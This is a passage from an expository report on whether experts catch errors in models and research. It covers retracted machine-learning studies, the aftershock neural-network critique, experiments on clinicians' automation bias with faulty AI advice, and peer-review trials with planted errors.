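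Correction has been slow. In *Retraction Note*, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin (2025) withdrew a 2022 paper on predicting cancer prognosis after they could not reproduce their results with an updated method. The journal *iMeta* published an *Expression of Concern* (2024) about a paper on the prognosis of adrenocortical carcinoma, the cancer in the *Hepandensovirus* example, and the paper's authors agreed to reanalyse their data. *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability* (Ma, Su and colleagues, April 2026) reported that researchers were still citing and using the error-prone early datasets.

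The retraction did not settle whether different cancers have different microbes. *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* (Ge, Lu and colleagues, 2024) extended the Johns Hopkins reanalysis to 5,734 samples from 25 types of cancer. Salzberg told ecancer that the group had found no associations for many types (*In extensive sequencing study scientists find few links between cancer and microbiome*). Ma and colleagues compared that group's data with the original team's cleaned data and were more positive. For at least 19 of 24 types of cancer, the microbial profile in one dataset was closer to the same cancer's profile in the other than to the profiles of other cancers. But both datasets come from the same stored sequences, so they could also agree about contaminants from a hospital or laboratory. Both were good at detecting papillomavirus but poor at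 identifying patients with known *Helicobacter pylori* or hepatitis B infections.

### Suicidal thoughts from brain scans

In October 2017, Marcel Just of Carnegie Mellon University, David Brent of the University of Pittsburgh and their colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that a model could identify people with suicidal thoughts from brain scans with 91% accuracy. The work helped Just and Brent win a five-year, $3.8 million grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health for a larger study. Reviewers' reports are usually confidential, but reporters obtained the records of this paper's review for Retraction Watch's *How a now-retracted study got published in the first place*.

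The researchers scanned 79 young adults while they thought about words such as "death", "trouble" and "carefree". They excluded people whose scans they considered too noisy, and based their main analysis on 17 participants with suicidal thoughts and 17 without. They tested their model by cross-validation, holding out one person at a time. It correctly classified 15 of the 17 people with suicidal thoughts and 16 of the 17 others.

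Even if the method had been sound, such a small sample would have left considerable doubt about the true accuracy. A standard 95% confidence interval for 31 correct answers out of 34 runs from about 77% to 97%. This interval does not account for how the researchers chose the 34 people.

Three experts reviewed the manuscript. One called the results "remarkable" but asked to see more of the data behind them. Another was worried that the main analysis left out more than half of the participants. Even if this had not biased the model, the reviewer wrote, the approach was probably of limited use for the general population. The third wanted the authors to test the model on a separate group of people.

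The authors revised the paper, and the two more critical reviewers read it again. One still objected that the authors had "cherry-picked" the 34 participants. In the revision, the authors clarified that they had applied the same algorithms to 21 of the people they had excluded, with an accuracy of 87%. This reassured the other reviewer at first, but the reviewer then noticed irregularities in the details of that analysis, feared that the authors had taken liberties to improve their results, and again asked for an independent replication "without the 'fudge factors'".

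In July 2017 the journal's chief editor, Stavroula Kousta, rejected the paper. She wrote that the reviewers' concerns ruled out publication unless the authors repeated the study on new participants, and offered to consider a new version if they did. Three months later the journal published the paper without new participants. The published version presented the 21 previously excluded people as a second sample that replicated the findings. The records do not show why Kousta changed her mind, and the journal declined to discuss it.

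The reviewers had identified the paper's weaknesses from the manuscript alone, but they had not located a specific error in the computation. Finding one required the code and data, which Just and colleagues had made available. Timothy Verstynen, also of Carnegie Mellon, and Konrad Kording of the University of Pennsylvania used them to try to replicate the work and failed. They sent the journal a critique that also raised concerns about bias in the model. While revising their reply, Just and colleagues confirmed that their method was flawed, and they retracted the paper in April 2023.

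By then the paper had been in print for five and a half years and had 134 citations. Scientists had criticised its small sample on Twitter soon after publication. When criticism resumed in 2019, the journal defended the paper as an important proof of concept that had passed thorough review. Part of the remaining delay may have been at the journal. A reader commenting on the Retraction Watch article wrote that the journal had received the critique in September 2020, more than two and a half years before publishing it.

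According to Just, the group had found an "error in the statistical analysis" that overstated the main result. He said the effect was still "present and clearly reliable" and that the group was preparing a new paper with corrected results. In the retraction notice, the authors also promised new data and analyses, in effect accepting what the reviewers had asked for in 2017.

The reviewers recommended rejecting the paper, for reasons that the later reanalysis largely supported. A survey that records only published errors would still count it as a failure of peer review.

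### Aftershock locations

Seismologists can describe fairly well the maximum strength of a large earthquake's aftershocks and how quickly they will die away, but forecasting where they will strike is harder. *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes* (DeVries, Viégas and colleagues, 2018) used a neural network to forecast these locations. The team, from Harvard and Google, used data on 199 large earthquakes around the world. They divided the area around each earthquake into cells and labelled each cell by whether it had at least one aftershock. For each cell, they calculated how the earthquake had changed the stress in the rock, which takes six numbers to describe. The network received the size of each number and the negative of that size, for a total of 12 inputs.

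The network reached an AUC of 0.849 on earthquakes held back for testing, compared with 0.583 for Coulomb failure stress change, the most widely used physical criterion. *Nature*'s news service announced that artificial intelligence "nails predictions of earthquake aftershocks".

#### A single neuron does as well

Arnaud Mignan, a seismologist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich, explains in *Forecasting aftershocks* (Mignan, 2019) why he was suspicious of the network built by DeVries and colleagues. Seismologists already knew that aftershocks become rarer with distance from the fault, following a simple mathematical curve. The network also looked too complex to him. A textbook network for recognising handwritten digits has two hidden layers and takes in 784 pixels, while DeVries and colleagues had used six layers for only 12 inputs. That would make sense only if aftershock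 patterns were far more complicated than digits.

With 50 nodes in each layer, the network had 13,451 adjustable numbers, or parameters. The first layer had 650 of them (12 × 50 weights and 50 constants), each of the other five layers had 2,550, and the output had 51. The code and data were public, so Mignan was able to rebuild the network and remove layers one after another, which hardly changed its performance.

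He and his colleague Marco Broccardo eventually got down to a single neuron, which is the same thing as logistic regression. Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, give the formula:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁ log₁₀ x))

Here p is the estimated probability of an aftershock in a cell, and x is the sum of the sizes of the stress changes there. The model has only two parameters, β₀ and β₁, but its AUC was 0.85, the same as the network's. The two models also had the same precision. Of the cells to which each model gave a probability of at least one half, only 5.4% had an aftershock.

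Mignan and Broccardo then did without stress altogether. They used the distance r from the cell to the part of the fault that had ruptured and the average distance d by which the two sides of the fault had slipped, both in metres:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ r + 1.16 log₁₀ d))

For an average slip of one metre, the formula gives 0.71 at a distance of 10 kilometres, 0.5 at about 24 kilometres and 0.19 at 100 kilometres. These values are better read as scores than as probabilities, because the researchers trained the models on data balanced between cells with and without aftershocks. The formula's AUC was 0.86, slightly above the network's. Both its inputs, slip and distance, are available soon after an earthquake, unlike the stress values, which depend on assumptions about the rock.

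*Nature* published the critique in October 2019, 13 months after the original paper, as *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction* (Mignan and Broccardo, 2019). Brendan Meade, the original paper's senior author, wrote the reply. According to Synced's *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals* (2019), he argued that the critique contained nothing new, because the original paper had already described in detail how closely a simpler model could approximate the network.

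He had a point, because DeVries and colleagues had used the network to look for a better physical criterion, and they had shown that several simple measures of stress explained most of its result. But this also means the network was not needed to make the forecasts. Mignan and Broccardo point out that DeVries and colleagues had already obtained an AUC of about 0.85 from such measures in 2017, without deep learning.

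#### The leakage complaint

Rajiv Shah, a data scientist at DataRobot, reports in *Stand Up for Best Practices* (2019) that he became suspicious when he read the paper and then examined its analysis. He found that the network's AUC was much higher on the test data than on the training data. This is the reverse of the usual pattern, so he concluded that there was leakage. He also objected that the network used six layers where a simpler model would do. He emailed DeVries about these concerns and got no answer, then spent six months preparing a submission to *Nature*.

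In January 2019 the journal told Shah that it saw no need for a correction, because DeVries and colleagues were mainly using machine learning to gain insight into nature and were not concerned with the details of algorithm design. In a letter to the journal, DeVries and Meade denied that the criticism had any scientific foundation and wrote, "We are earthquake scientists". Shah replied in his article that anyone who uses a predictive model to support a finding is responsible for the quality of the modelling, whatever their field.

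Shah is right about that, and the journal's answer did not address whether the test was sound. But a high test score does not prove leakage. The test set contained only 57 large earthquakes, and their aftershocks may have been easier to locate than those in the training set.

The single neuron's AUC of 0.85 shows that a simple measure of stress can rank cells well, even if leakage inflated the network's score. AUC measures only how well a model ranks the cells, and a model with one input ranks them by that input whatever values its parameters take, as long as it gets the direction right. Leakage from the training data could therefore hardly have affected the single neuron's score.

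#### A needless model or an invalid result

Mignan and Broccardo's critique shows that a simpler model could have made the network's predictions, but not that the measurement behind the result was wrong. Mignan told Synced that the network was "significantly overfitting", but overfitting should have shown up on the test earthquakes, where the network did as well as the single neuron. In the cancer study, by contrast, the accuracy came at least partly from values the analysis itself had created.

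This difference helps to explain why *Nature* published the aftershock critique alongside a reply and let the paper stand. The paper's claim that simple stress measures rank aftershock locations better than the Coulomb criterion did not depend on the network. That claim could still be wrong for another reason. Mignan suspects that DeVries and colleagues calculated the Coulomb criterion in a way that lowered its score, and that it would also score about 0.85 under a different assumption about how much stress an earthquake releases, though he calls this speculation.

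The news coverage gave readers a false impression of what deep learning had contributed. Similar doubts apply to much of the field. In *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)*, Mignan and Broccardo (2019) reviewed 77 papers and found that only 47% compared the neural network with another method or a random forecast.

### The three cases side by side

| | Cancer microbiome | Suicidal thoughts | Aftershocks |
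|---|---|---|---|
| Published claim | Microbes identify types of cancer, mostly with 95 to 100% accuracy | Brain scans identify people with suicidal thoughts with 91% accuracy | A neural network locates aftershocks with an AUC of 0.849, against 0.583 for the usual criterion |
| Problem | Human DNA counted as bacterial, and normalisation that marked types of cancer | Flawed statistical method, tested on 34 of 79 participants | Network no better than one neuron; leakage alleged but not established |
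| Who raised it | Cancer and genomics researchers | The journal's reviewers, then two outside scientists | A data scientist and, separately, two earthquake researchers |
| First clue | Microbes that do not live in humans | Excluded participants and no new sample | Too many layers for 12 inputs, and a test score above the training score |
| What the critics used | Raw and normalised counts, code and original sequences | The manuscript for the reviewers; code and data for the reanalysis | Code and data |
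| Time from publication to outcome | 4 years 3 months | About 5 years 6 months | 13 months |
| Outcome | Retracted | Retracted | Critique and reply published; paper stands |
| Authors' position | Agreed to the retraction, but the corresponding author maintains the main conclusions | Admitted the error, but maintain that there is an effect | Reject the criticism |

These cases cannot show how often experts catch errors, because we only know about the errors that someone caught. They also come from prominent papers with shared data and code. A similar error in an obscure paper would have attracted fewer critics, and private data would have left them less to check.

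## What experts do when they are shown a faulty model

Many experiments in which researchers plant a fault in a model, or in its advice, come from medicine. Participants see a patient's details and a computer's suggestion, and the researchers compare their answers with the correct ones. This measures how much participants rely on the suggestion, which is not quite the same as whether they detect the fault. A doctor who gives the right diagnosis despite a wrong suggestion may have realised that the model is faulty, or may just have trusted her own reading of the case.

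### A biased model for diagnosing lung patients

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues ran an experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, published in *JAMA* in 2023 and described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The participants worked in 13 US states, according to a government summary, AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

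The clinicians assessed two cases without AI input, with an accuracy of about 73%, and six more with a model's prediction. The trade publication McKnight's Senior Living reports that three of these predictions were sound and three were systematically biased. One of the biased models, for example, relied on a shortcut and gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. A random half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap marking the parts of the X-ray that the prediction depended on.

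| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from the baseline, in points |
|---|---|
| Sound prediction | +2.9 |
| Sound prediction with heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased prediction | −11.3 |
| Biased prediction with heatmap | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered only about two points of the loss, a difference that Healthcare Dive reports was not statistically significant. Yet they did show the fault. In an example from the University of Michigan, the heatmap marked signs of age such as bone density, well outside the lungs. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it anyway. They surely knew that pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, but Jabbour says a clinician has to understand what a heatmap shows about the model, which is a different skill from reading an X-ray.

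The harm from a biased prediction was much larger than the benefit from a sound one. If these averages held elsewhere, a model without heatmaps would do more harm than good once more than about one in five of its predictions were biased in this way (2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3) ≈ 0.20).

### Biased advice in two wordings

A clinician could in principle have spotted the fault in Jabbour's study from a single heatmap, but some faults show up only when someone compares many cases. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested a fault of this kind on 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Participants read summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers told them to call the police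 only if they believed the man might turn violent. They varied the man's race and religion at random, so the same call could concern a white man for one participant and an African-American man for another.

Adam and colleagues created the faulty adviser by training GPT-2, an early language model, on 2,000 short sentences until it suggested calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. They also made an unbiased version. Some participants got no advice, some got a recommendation from one of the two versions, such as "you should call for police help", and the rest got only a flag showing that the model had marked the call for risk of violence.

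The table gives odds ratios for calling the police. A ratio of 1 means the man's race or religion made no difference. If participants called the police for 30% of white men, a ratio of 1.54 would mean they called for about 40% of African-American men in the same situations.

| Advice | Clinicians: African-American men | Clinicians: Muslim men | Non-experts: African-American men | Non-experts: Muslim men |
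|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Biased recommendation | 1.54 | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.72 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

Only the four ratios for biased recommendations differ significantly from 1. Clinicians were about as easy to sway as non-experts. This result is weaker evidence about domain experts than Jabbour's because, as Adam and colleagues acknowledge, choosing between an ambulance and the police is not strictly a medical decision.

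The wording had a large effect. When the biased model recommended calling the police, clinicians' odds of doing so were 2.8 times as high as when it did not. A flag from the same model had no significant effect on whether they called. This does not show that the flags helped clinicians discover the bias, because nobody saw the same call with a different man in it, the comparison that would have revealed it. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model raised so many flags that clinicians found them unreasonable. Clinicians still gave some weight to flags from the unbiased model, whereas non-experts largely ignored flags from both. Softer wording can therefore limit the damage from a bad model, though it may also make a good one less useful.

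### Experience and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own judgement. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning. The review's clearest experimental estimate of the bias comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023).

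In that experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, the standard set of categories for breast imaging. They believed a new AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
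|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made hardly any difference when the system's suggestions were correct. When they were wrong, the very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones, but still misrated over half of the images. The very experienced group had practised for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The system displayed a heatmap, as in Jabbour's experiment, but this evidently did not prevent the errors.

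*Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying these percentages to practice, partly because the system was not a real product. Radiologists might also grow suspicious of a tool that was wrong on 30% of images if they used it for months. And five people are too few to show precisely how much long experience helps.

A study of a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious regions on mammograms found a similar effect. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues had ten readers interpret mammograms without the tool and then, six weeks later, with it. The tool's errors were real rather than planted. On 14 cancer cases that the tool had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. The same readers did both readings,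 so differences in skill between readers cannot explain the fall.

However, readers did not accept everything the tool suggested. On normal mammograms that it had wrongly marked as suspicious, they correctly cleared 39% with the tool and only 21% without it. Readers can examine a false mark and reject it, but they have no mark to examine when the tool misses a cancer. In eye-tracking data, readers fixated slightly less often on the cancer cases the tool had missed, 0.44 times per second with the tool compared with 0.47 without it. The difference is small but consistent with readers searching less carefully when the tool marks nothing.

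Experts may also be better protected from a model's errors because they form an opinion before they look at its answer. Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, gave 22 physicians two minutes for each of 16 written cases and asked for up to three diagnoses. Half of the physicians also received a list of ten diagnoses from an AI system. In the eight cases where the list did not include the right answer, 56% of the diagnoses from physicians who had the list were on it, about 15 percentage points more than among physicians who did not see it.

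Over all 16 cases, the list had a smaller and statistically non-significant effect on senior physicians. Most senior physicians and residents said they came up with their own diagnoses before checking the list, while most interns said they looked at the list soon after reading the case. This is only suggestive, since each group had 11 physicians and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance.

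### Advice from a language model

Language models may also make automation bias more likely, because they give their suggestions in fluent, confident prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible, but the review found no study that had tested it directly.

A September 2026 trial provides some evidence on how physicians respond to a language model's mistakes, though not on whether fluent wording is to blame. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose cases were deliberately difficult. In a random selection of the consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. The doctors' final three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with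 the suggestions, compared with 62.3% without them.

The assistant also produced suggestions during the other consultations, but the doctors could not see them, so Cusacovich and colleagues could estimate how often a doctor would make the same mistake as the assistant without seeing its suggestion. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis agreed with it in 55.8% of the consultations where the suggestion was visible and in 38.8% of those where it was hidden. This 17-point gap is close to the one Harada and colleagues found, but it was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.89 to 5.19, which is compatible with no effect or a very large one.

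Without the hidden suggestions as a comparison, the trial would seem to show that doctors adopted more than half of the assistant's wrong diagnoses, when they would probably have made most of those mistakes on their own. But because doctors and the assistant often got the same cases wrong, a doctor is a weaker check on the assistant than an independent second opinion would be.

The trial has other limits. The errors were not planted, and one of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, and much stronger models have since come out. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but doctors might also trust it more.

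### Whether seeing inside a model helps

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can see how a model works are better at catching its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 laypeople estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model that added a fixed amount for each unit of a feature, such as each bathroom. Some saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features or eight, but both versions gave nearly the same predictions, so the main difference between the groups was how the researchers presented the model.

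The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. To exploit this, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the predicted price was much too high. Participants who saw the formula corrected the price less than those who did not, even though the formula showed the $350,000 per bathroom. The result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American median. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without a model estimated the price more accurately than people with one.

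Seeing the formula did help people work out what the two-feature model would predict, but people can understand a model's calculation and still miss a case it does not fit. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that participants were so occupied with the formula that they overlooked the odd apartment. In their last experiment, they told some participants that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

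It may also help to make an estimate before seeing the model. In the third experiment, participants priced all the apartments before they learned that there was a model. Those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than participants in the first two experiments had. Because this compares separate experiments, the evidence is weaker than for the warning message, but it is consistent with how the senior physicians told Harada and colleagues they worked.

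### Judging the model itself

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people to judge whether a model was any good, which is a different task from pricing an apartment or diagnosing a patient. The model identified dog breeds in photographs, and participants rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some saw a sound model, and others saw one that relied on a shortcut. The researchers had created the shortcut by adding a signal, such as a text tag, to the training images of one breed.

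One group of participants, chosen at random, learned about possible shortcuts in advance, while the other group did not. Participants received either no explanation of the model's predictions or one of three kinds:

- A heatmap (a method called SmoothGrad) marks the parts of a picture that most affect the prediction.
- A concept test (TCAV) measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user names and illustrates with example pictures, such as floppy ears.
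- A ranking of training images shows which of them had the most influence on a prediction.

The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Sound model, warned | Shortcut model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranking of training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

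Without a warning or an explanation, people rated the shortcut model as highly as the sound one. Each kind of explanation lowered the shortcut model's rating to 3, the middle of the scale, which suggests doubt but not rejection. The ranking of training images lowered the sound model's rating just as much, so it did not help people tell the two apart. Only participants who had both a warning and the concept test clearly rejected the shortcut model, giving it a median rating of 2.

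A warning alone did not help. Participants who were warned but had no explanation rated the sound model 3 and the shortcut model 4 on a five-point scale. A one-point difference is a coarse measure, but there is no sign that telling people to look for shortcuts is enough for them to find one.

The participants were not domain experts. About half had trained a machine learning model, and 51 described themselves as machine learning researchers or practitioners, but 52 had no familiarity with the field. A group of specialists might have done better than this mixed group.

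The explanations themselves caused some of the difficulty. A concept test covers only the concepts that someone thinks to test. A heatmap can mark a text tag only if the user happens to choose a picture that contains one. Adebayo and colleagues also ran tests without participants, using X-rays of hands and knees as well as dog pictures. When the images contained no tag, the heatmaps did not clearly show that the model relied on tags. When a tag was present, the heatmaps often highlighted it even for sound models that did not use it. None of the methods reliably exposed a model that relied on a blurred background.

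The problem was different in Jabbour's study, where the heatmaps marked the right fault but clinicians still followed the biased prediction. An explanation works only if it reveals the fault and the reader recognises it and changes their decision.

### The asthma rule

In one well-documented case, people did read a model and catch a dangerous fault. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe a project from the mid-1990s that aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate model was a neural network. On one dataset, its AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Another program, trained on the same patients, was less accurate but expressed what it had learned as readable rules. One of them amounted to:

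*if the patient has a history of asthma, the risk of dying from pneumonia is lower*

The people building the models were the first to question the rule that asthma patients had a lower risk of dying. Caruana (2017) writes in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, "You don't need a background in medicine to question this rule." At the next project meeting, they asked the doctors, who thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. Asthma patients tend to notice breathing problems and seek care sooner. Because doctors consider them to be at high risk, hospitals usually admitted them at once, often to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used the pattern to decide who could go home might have denied asthma patients the care that had lowered their risk.

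Testing on held-out patients could not have exposed the problem, because the pattern held for them too. Whether the pattern is an error depends on what the model is for. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting its costs would want the model to include it.

The team assumed the neural network had learned the same thing. They could have corrected it for asthma, but they couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns it contained. They therefore decided to use only models that people could read, such as logistic regression.

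About two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to data on 14,199 of the patients with a newer kind of readable model. It has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, and g converts it to a risk score. Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one feature raises or lowers the score, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. Because the model adds these parts, a doctor can inspect each one as a graph and redraw or delete it. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843 on the same data.

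The new model showed the asthma pattern again. It also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk of death, probably for similar reasons. The team that caught the asthma rule in the 1990s had missed these two patterns in the same data. According to Caruana, the earlier program had not produced a rule about chest pain, so the team had nothing to question.

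### Why people caught this fault and missed others

The asthma rule was easier to catch than the faults in the experiments because it described the model's behaviour for every asthma patient in a single line. Jabbour's clinicians saw one prediction at a time and would have had to work out the general pattern from a few patients. The people on the pneumonia project were also deciding whether a model was safe to use, while the clinicians were diagnosing patients. The project also had both methods experts, who noticed the rule, and domain experts, who could explain where it came from.

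Whether people notice a fault also depends on the kind of fault. The asthma rule looks wrong as soon as someone reads it. Adding $350,000 for a bathroom is reasonable for most apartments in an expensive part of New York and fails only for an unusual one. Reading a model can reveal an absurd rule, but it may do little to help people notice when a sensible rule doesn't apply. This would explain why transparency helped Caruana's team but not the participants in the apartment experiments.

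Caruana and colleagues describe one project in which people noticed a problem, but nobody knows how many other teams read a similar rule and did not question it. The experiments recorded failures as well as successes, so they are a better guide to how often people go wrong, at least under the conditions tested.

### From single cases to research findings

Experts may catch fewer errors under those conditions than they would when reviewing a research finding. Harada's physicians had two minutes per case, and the readers in Chen's study typically spent about half a minute on a mammogram. A reviewer can spend hours on a paper and return to it the next day. Reviewers also know that their job is to look for faults, while the participants in the medical experiments were mainly trying to diagnose correctly.

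In other respects, reviewers are worse off. The clinicians could check a suggestion against the X-ray and laboratory results, and the radiologists could check it against the mammogram, but reviewers mostly have only a paper's text. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify. If that also holds for research, reviewers may be more inclined to trust results that are harder for them to check.

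Clinicians can also compare a suggestion with their own diagnosis, but a reviewer who reads that a model reached an AUC of 0.95 may not know what figure to expect. Mignan had an expectation when he read the aftershock paper because he knew how aftershocks become rarer with distance. Reviewers might benefit from writing down what accuracy they consider plausible before they see the results, much as the apartment participants benefited from estimating prices first, but none of these experiments tested that.

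The study by Adebayo and colleagues comes closest of these to a review, because its participants had to judge a model rather than a case, but they had no paper to read and no methods section to question. The medical experiments are more relevant to a paper's authors, who work with a model's output every day and may come to trust it, than to its reviewers. Experiments that planted errors in whole manuscripts provide more direct evidence about reviewers.

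## Why experts miss these errors

An expert corrects an error only if three steps all succeed. She needs access to material that shows the error, she has to recognise it there, and she has to get somebody to act on it, whether that is the author, an editor or the people relying on the finding. The chance of a correction is the product of the chances of the three steps, each on the condition that the earlier ones succeeded:

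P(correction) = P(access) × P(recognition | access) × P(action | access and recognition)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of a paper's errors are visible in its text, that a reviewer recognises 30% of the visible errors, and that half of the errors she recognises lead to a correction. She then prompts corrections to 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.06, or 6%, of all the errors, even though the rate at each step is at least 30%. If every error were visible, the figure would rise to 15%. If she instead recognised every visible error, it would rise to 20%.

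Extra readers help only with errors that are visible in the material they have. In the same example, each reader has a 15% chance of recognising a visible error and getting it corrected, so ten readers working independently would correct about 80% of the visible errors (1 − 0.85¹⁰). If all ten had only the text, where 40% of the errors are visible, they would correct about 32% of all the errors, and even a thousand readers couldn't correct more than 40%.

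In the best-documented cases, checking failed at different steps. Nobody could see the errors in the civil war papers without the code. The microbes in the cancer study were listed on a public website, but someone had to look up where they live. The reviewers of the brain-scan paper objected, but the journal published it anyway.

### What reviewers can see

*Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026), a survey of randomised experiments on peer review, notes that reviewers do not replicate or reanalyse results. They judge whether a paper is plausible, rigorous and coherent from indirect signs, such as its choice of methods and its fit with existing knowledge. A paper with leakage, such as feature selection on all the data, including the test data, can still show all of these signs.

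Reviewers can ask for missing information only if they notice it is missing. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. These deficiencies were real rather than planted for the study. Reminders don't seem to help much. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023), a systematic review, combined two trials in which journals emailed reviewers reminders to check the items on a reporting checklist. The share of items that the papers reported adequately rose by two percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 6).

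Reviewers also have little time. In the one trial for which *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* gives figures, they spent an average of just under two hours on each paper. That is enough to read a manuscript carefully, but seldom enough to obtain the data, get someone else's code running and repeat the analysis. Publishing code hardly changes the number of corrections if nobody has time to read it.

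### Errors planted in manuscripts

Several medical journals have planted errors in manuscripts to measure how many their reviewers would find. All the errors were in the text, so these experiments come close to isolating the second step, recognition.

For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses, including inconsistent statistics and misinterpreted findings, to a paper the *BMJ* had accepted on cognitive impairment and mortality in older adults. They sent the altered paper to 420 reviewers, and the 221 who replied commented on two of the eight weaknesses on average. Hiding the authors' names, asking reviewers to sign their reports, or telling them they were part of a study made no significant difference to that number.

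Boudreau recounts a harsher test at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, which Baxt and colleagues described in the same year. They wrote up an invented trial of the drug propranolol for migraine and put ten major and 13 minor errors in it. In this trial, the researchers supposedly flipped a coin at midnight to choose the next day's treatment. The 203 reviewers who responded did not mention 68% of the major errors and 75% of the minor ones.

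In the largest experiment, which also tested training, Schroter, Black and colleagues planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three published reports of randomised trials and sent the reports to *BMJ* reviewers over several months (*Effects of training on quality of peer review*, 2004). Their later analysis of the same trial, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), gives the averages for each paper.

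| Experiment | Errors planted | Average number found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Baxt and colleagues (major errors) | 10 | 3.2 | 32% |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper (major errors) | 9 | 2.58 | 29% |
| Schroter and colleagues, second paper (major errors) | 9 | 2.71 | 30% |
| Schroter and colleagues, third paper (major errors) | 9 | 3.0 | 33% |

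These rates probably understate how many errors reviewers noticed, because the experimenters could count only the errors that reviewers wrote down. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject the paper. But the reviewers in their trial knew the papers were part of a study, which could have made them more careful than usual.

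Some errors were much easier to find than others. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper noticed that its randomisation was biased, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it. Reviewers often missed errors related to the study's context.

This unevenness limits what a journal gains from using several reviewers. If each of three reviewers had an independent 30% chance of finding any given error, together they would miss 0.7³, or 34%, of the errors. Suppose instead that half the errors are easy, with a 55% chance of detection, and half are hard, with a 5% chance. The average is still 30%, but the three reviewers would miss 9% of the easy errors and 86% of the hard ones, or 47% overall, because the second and third reviewers would mostly find errors the first had already found.

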